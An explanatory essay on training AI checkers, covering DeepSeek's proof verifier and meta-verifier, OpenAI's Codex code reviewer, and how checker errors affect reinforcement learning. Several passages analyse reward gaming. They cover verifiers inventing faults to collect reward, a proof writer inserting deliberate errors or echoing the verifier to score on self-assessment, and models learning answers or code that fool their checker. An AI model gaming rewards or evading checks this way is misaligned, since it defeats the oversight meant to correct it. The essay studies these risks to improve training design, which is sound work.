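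DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a minor error and 0 for a fatal one. The checker, which DeepSeek calls a verifier, had to list a proof's faults and then give its own score. Provided it used the right format, it earned

1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|.

When a proof is either perfect or fatally flawed, this scheme rewards accuracy with a threshold of 50%. The checker does best to give a score of 1 if the chance of a fatal flaw is below 50%, and 0 if it is above. If the chance is 30%, for example, the average reward is 0.7 for a score of 1, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0.3 for a score of 0.

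However, the reward depended only on the score, so the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct score, even if the faults it listed didn't exist. That verdict counts as a hit but doesn't help anyone repair the proof.

DeepSeek's solution was to check the list of faults as well:

1. Mathematicians rated a sample of the verifier's analyses at 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score.
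2. DeepSeek used these ratings to train a second checker, the "meta-verifier", to rate analyses itself.
3. It then trained the verifier again and multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

Because DeepSeek multiplies the two numbers, a checker that gives the correct score but invents faults gets no reward. Averaging them would have given it half the maximum.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Some of the increase may reflect the meta-verifier's mistakes, because training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ratings from it.

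The new rule could also have raised the verifier's threshold for flagging a proof. Suppose the meta-verifier gives full marks to any analysis that reports no faults, and the verifier can name a real fault in only half of the flawed proofs it flags. Flagging a flawed proof then earns half as much as before on average, and the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. We can't tell from the accuracy figure whether this happened, because fewer false alarms could have offset the extra misses.

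Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *OmniVerifier-M1* that a combined reward for verdicts and explanations did little to improve the verdicts. Their checkers judged whether an image matched its description and, if it didn't, explained what was wrong. Under the combined reward, a checker could earn credit for its explanation only if its verdict was right, so a weak checker got little feedback on its explanations. Treating verdicts and explanations as separate tasks with separate rewards worked better.

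Zhang and colleagues also tried having the checker draw a box around the mistake instead of describing it. A formula can measure how much the box overlaps the correct one, so there is no second model for the checker to mislead. Checkers trained with boxes did about as well as those trained with written explanations, scoring 66.1% against 66.2% for one model and 67.1% against 67.0% for another.

### Replacing the human markers

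Because confirming a reported fault is usually easier than finding one, DeepSeek could mark new proofs without mathematicians. The verifier read each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every reading that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the readings that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure completely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training, and its scores agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

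Repeated readings reduce misses but add false alarms. At the running example's error rates, eight independent readings would produce at least one false alarm on 57% of sound proofs, so the meta-verifier has many false alarms to filter out. The reduction in misses may also be small, since the same model can overlook the same fault every time.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 readings or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. A verifier with a 10% false-alarm rate would pass a sound proof 64 times in a row only about once in 850 attempts, and one with a 1% rate would do so only about half the time. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, so false alarms on them must have been very rare. Mathematicians who marked the final proofs gave the system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which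 the best human score was 90.

### Rewarding a proof writer for admitting mistakes

DeepSeek also trained its proof writer to check its own work. At first, the writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. DeepSeek therefore had it follow each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded it with

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × self-assessment's score.

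The self-assessment is scored with the same formula as the verifier's reward. The formula multiplies a measure of how close the writer's score for its own work is to the verifier's score by the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. The table shows the total reward when the meta-verifier gives full marks.

| | Writer calls the proof complete | Writer calls it fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier finds it complete | 1.00 | 0.76 |
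| Verifier finds it fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |

A writer that submits a flawed proof earns a reward only if it reports the flaw. It would earn the most by finding and fixing the flaw before submitting the proof. Accurately reporting a flaw always earns 0.24 more than falsely claiming success, so the writer should report a flaw when it estimates that the verifier is more likely than not to reject the proof.

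This rule rewards agreement with the verifier, which is not quite the same as honesty. A writer that admits a fault the verifier has missed loses 0.24. The rule could also reward deliberate mistakes on very hard problems, because a writer that inserted an obvious error and described it correctly would earn 0.24. If the writer could describe its genuine errors correctly only half the time, a serious attempt would earn less than 0.24 on average whenever its chance of success was below about 19%.

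The training seems to have worked well. The writer made 32 attempts at each of a set of Olympiad problems and chose the one it scored highest, and the verifier rated these choices well above the average attempt. When the writer couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

DeepSeek's verifier mostly reports to other software. A checker that reports to people also uses up their time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its programming model. It examines proposed changes to a program and comments on possible bugs. They want it to make comments that maximise

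P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A comment is worth making if this is positive. If S is the cost saved, V the cost of checking and A the further cost of a false alarm, that means

P(correct) > (V + A) / (S + A).

This threshold has the same form as the one for a bounty hunter who pays a deposit. Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes of a developer's time, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. The reviewer should comment if its estimated probability of a bug is above 37.5%. For a bug that would waste 10 hours, the threshold is about 5%.

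Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes, and at 50 minutes per check, the threshold in the first example rises to 87.5%. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said she had first thought several comments on her own code were wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. She also said that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

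OpenAI prioritized precision over recall because developers stop using a reviewer that bothers them too often. Developers can adjust the balance through instructions, from reporting only the most critical bugs to reporting everything. Letting the reviewer read the whole codebase and run programs increased the number of critical bugs it caught and reduced its false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues call the loss of recall modest but don't estimate how much harm the missed bugs do. In the running example, raising the threshold from 25% to 50% would prevent 36 false alarms and let through 20 more faults. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does less than 1.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. The higher threshold would also make a pass less reassuring, because the share of passed items with a fault would rise from 3.3% to 5.3%. Trębacz said people had already started to rely on the reviewer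 as proof that code was safe.

Within OpenAI, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the author to change the code. This is only a rough guide to precision, because developers may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. It doesn't measure recall. OpenAI has also seen fewer changes that later needed bug fixes, which is more relevant to misses, but it gives no figure.

The reviewer's comments led to changes 46% of the time when Codex wrote all the code, compared with 53% when people wrote it. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in people's code. One possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may repeat its mistakes when reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, but they are watching for code that avoids detection.

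### Why a checker used in training can be stricter

OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks that score code while a model is learning to write it. These checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues think over-sensitivity is acceptable. No developer has to read the false alarms, while a miss rewards the model for writing a bug. The checks can also use extra information about the task instead of inferring what the developer wanted.

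Using one checker for both jobs could therefore make it unsuitable for either. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model optimized too strongly to satisfy a strict checker may learn to write overly cautious code. Whether a strict checker is better for training depends on how false alarms and misses each affect what the model learns.

### How a checker's errors affect learning

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Rejecting a right answer is a false alarm, and accepting a wrong one is a miss.

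If the checker's errors are random, a right answer earns a reward with a probability of 1 minus the false-alarm rate, and a wrong one with a probability equal to the miss rate. The average difference between them is

J = 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proves that a checker's errors scale the learning signal by J. The checker in the running example, with 10% false alarms and 20% misses, keeps 70% of the signal. When J is zero, the rewards contain no information, and when J is negative, they train the model toward wrong answers.

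Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this on a small model trained on about 10,000 Python problems. They added random errors to the test results and trained the model five times at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong answers accepted (misses) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | J | Problems solved after training |
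|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Their theory predicts that as long as J is positive, random errors only slow learning, so a model with a poor checker would eventually catch up. The experiment ended after two passes through the problems, too soon to confirm this.

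At the same J of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The gap was only 1.4 percentage points on one small model, but the theory can explain it. Early in training, about one answer in eight was right, so a checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards about five wrong answers for every right one, while a checker that rejects 70% of right answers gives few rewards, but only to right answers.

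The training method also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes rare rewards count for more. In Rad and colleagues' formula, the signal is J divided by this standard deviation. So when one answer in eight is right, the signal is about 2.3 times as strong with the checker that wrongly rejects as with the one that wrongly accepts.

The same formula gives the opposite result once the model gets more than half its answers right. When it gets seven in eight right, the checker that wrongly accepts has the advantage, again by a factor of 2.3. So the case for training with a strict checker is strongest on problems the model usually fails.

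### Rules, judges and appeals

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected way, while AI judges more often accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* used each as the source of reward in training four models, then compared the models' average scores on six sets of math problems. All four scored lower after training with the AI judge. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, improved from 12.6% to 15.9% with the rule-based checker but fell to 8.7% with the judge.

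This doesn't prove that misses are worse than false alarms, because the judge may have made more errors of both kinds. On one set of problems, according to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false alarms and no misses, while an AI checker had 16.2% false alarms and 33.6% misses. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the AI checker.

Developers can try to reduce false alarms by having a small AI model recheck answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Xu and colleagues in which this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points. In the four-model comparison, however, rechecking lowered the average score of three models, perhaps because the small model also accepted wrong answers.

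It worked better to use the appeals only to estimate the false-alarm rate and then adjust the learning signal for that rate. All four models beat the plain rule-based checker, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But the adjustment relies on errors being random, and Gupta and Joshi report that it failed in another study, by Zhu and Kang, where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes.

### When an imperfect checker is good enough

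Some experiments suggest that training can tolerate many errors by the checker. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained a model on 374 short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. With up to 20% reversed, the model's average score on 90 other problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89% it reached with correct results. With 30% reversed, the score was about two points lower than with correct results. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the 20% case runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

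These errors were relatively harmless because the researchers reversed the results for every answer to a problem at once, which misleads the model about that problem but leaves the comparisons between answers to other problems intact. When they instead reversed 10% of results for individual answers or tests, the best score fell from 90% to about 85% or 86%. Their experiments can't show which kind of error is worse, because swapping the two error rates hardly changes the learning signal in their design.

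They also replaced the tests with AI judges. Training raised the model's score from 49% to 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but only to 70% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs that the small judge accepted were wrong. This fits the idea that misses do more harm than false alarms, although there was only one run with each judge.

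Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lv and colleagues in which one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% after training on correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

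### Errors that are not random

The calculations with J no longer apply if a model can learn which answers fool the checker. In controlled experiments on arithmetic, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) found that random errors mostly slowed learning, as did consistently rejecting certain right answers. When the checker consistently accepted certain wrong answers that the model could learn to produce, performance could stop improving early or collapse. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which would happen, because the model could make a rare error common.

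Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring misses and false alarms separately, on the model's own answers, at both the start and the end of training. A checker may also get worse because the answers get harder to judge. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that they cite, which did not involve training, the same checker missed 32% of the wrong answers from weaker models and 83% of those from stronger ones.
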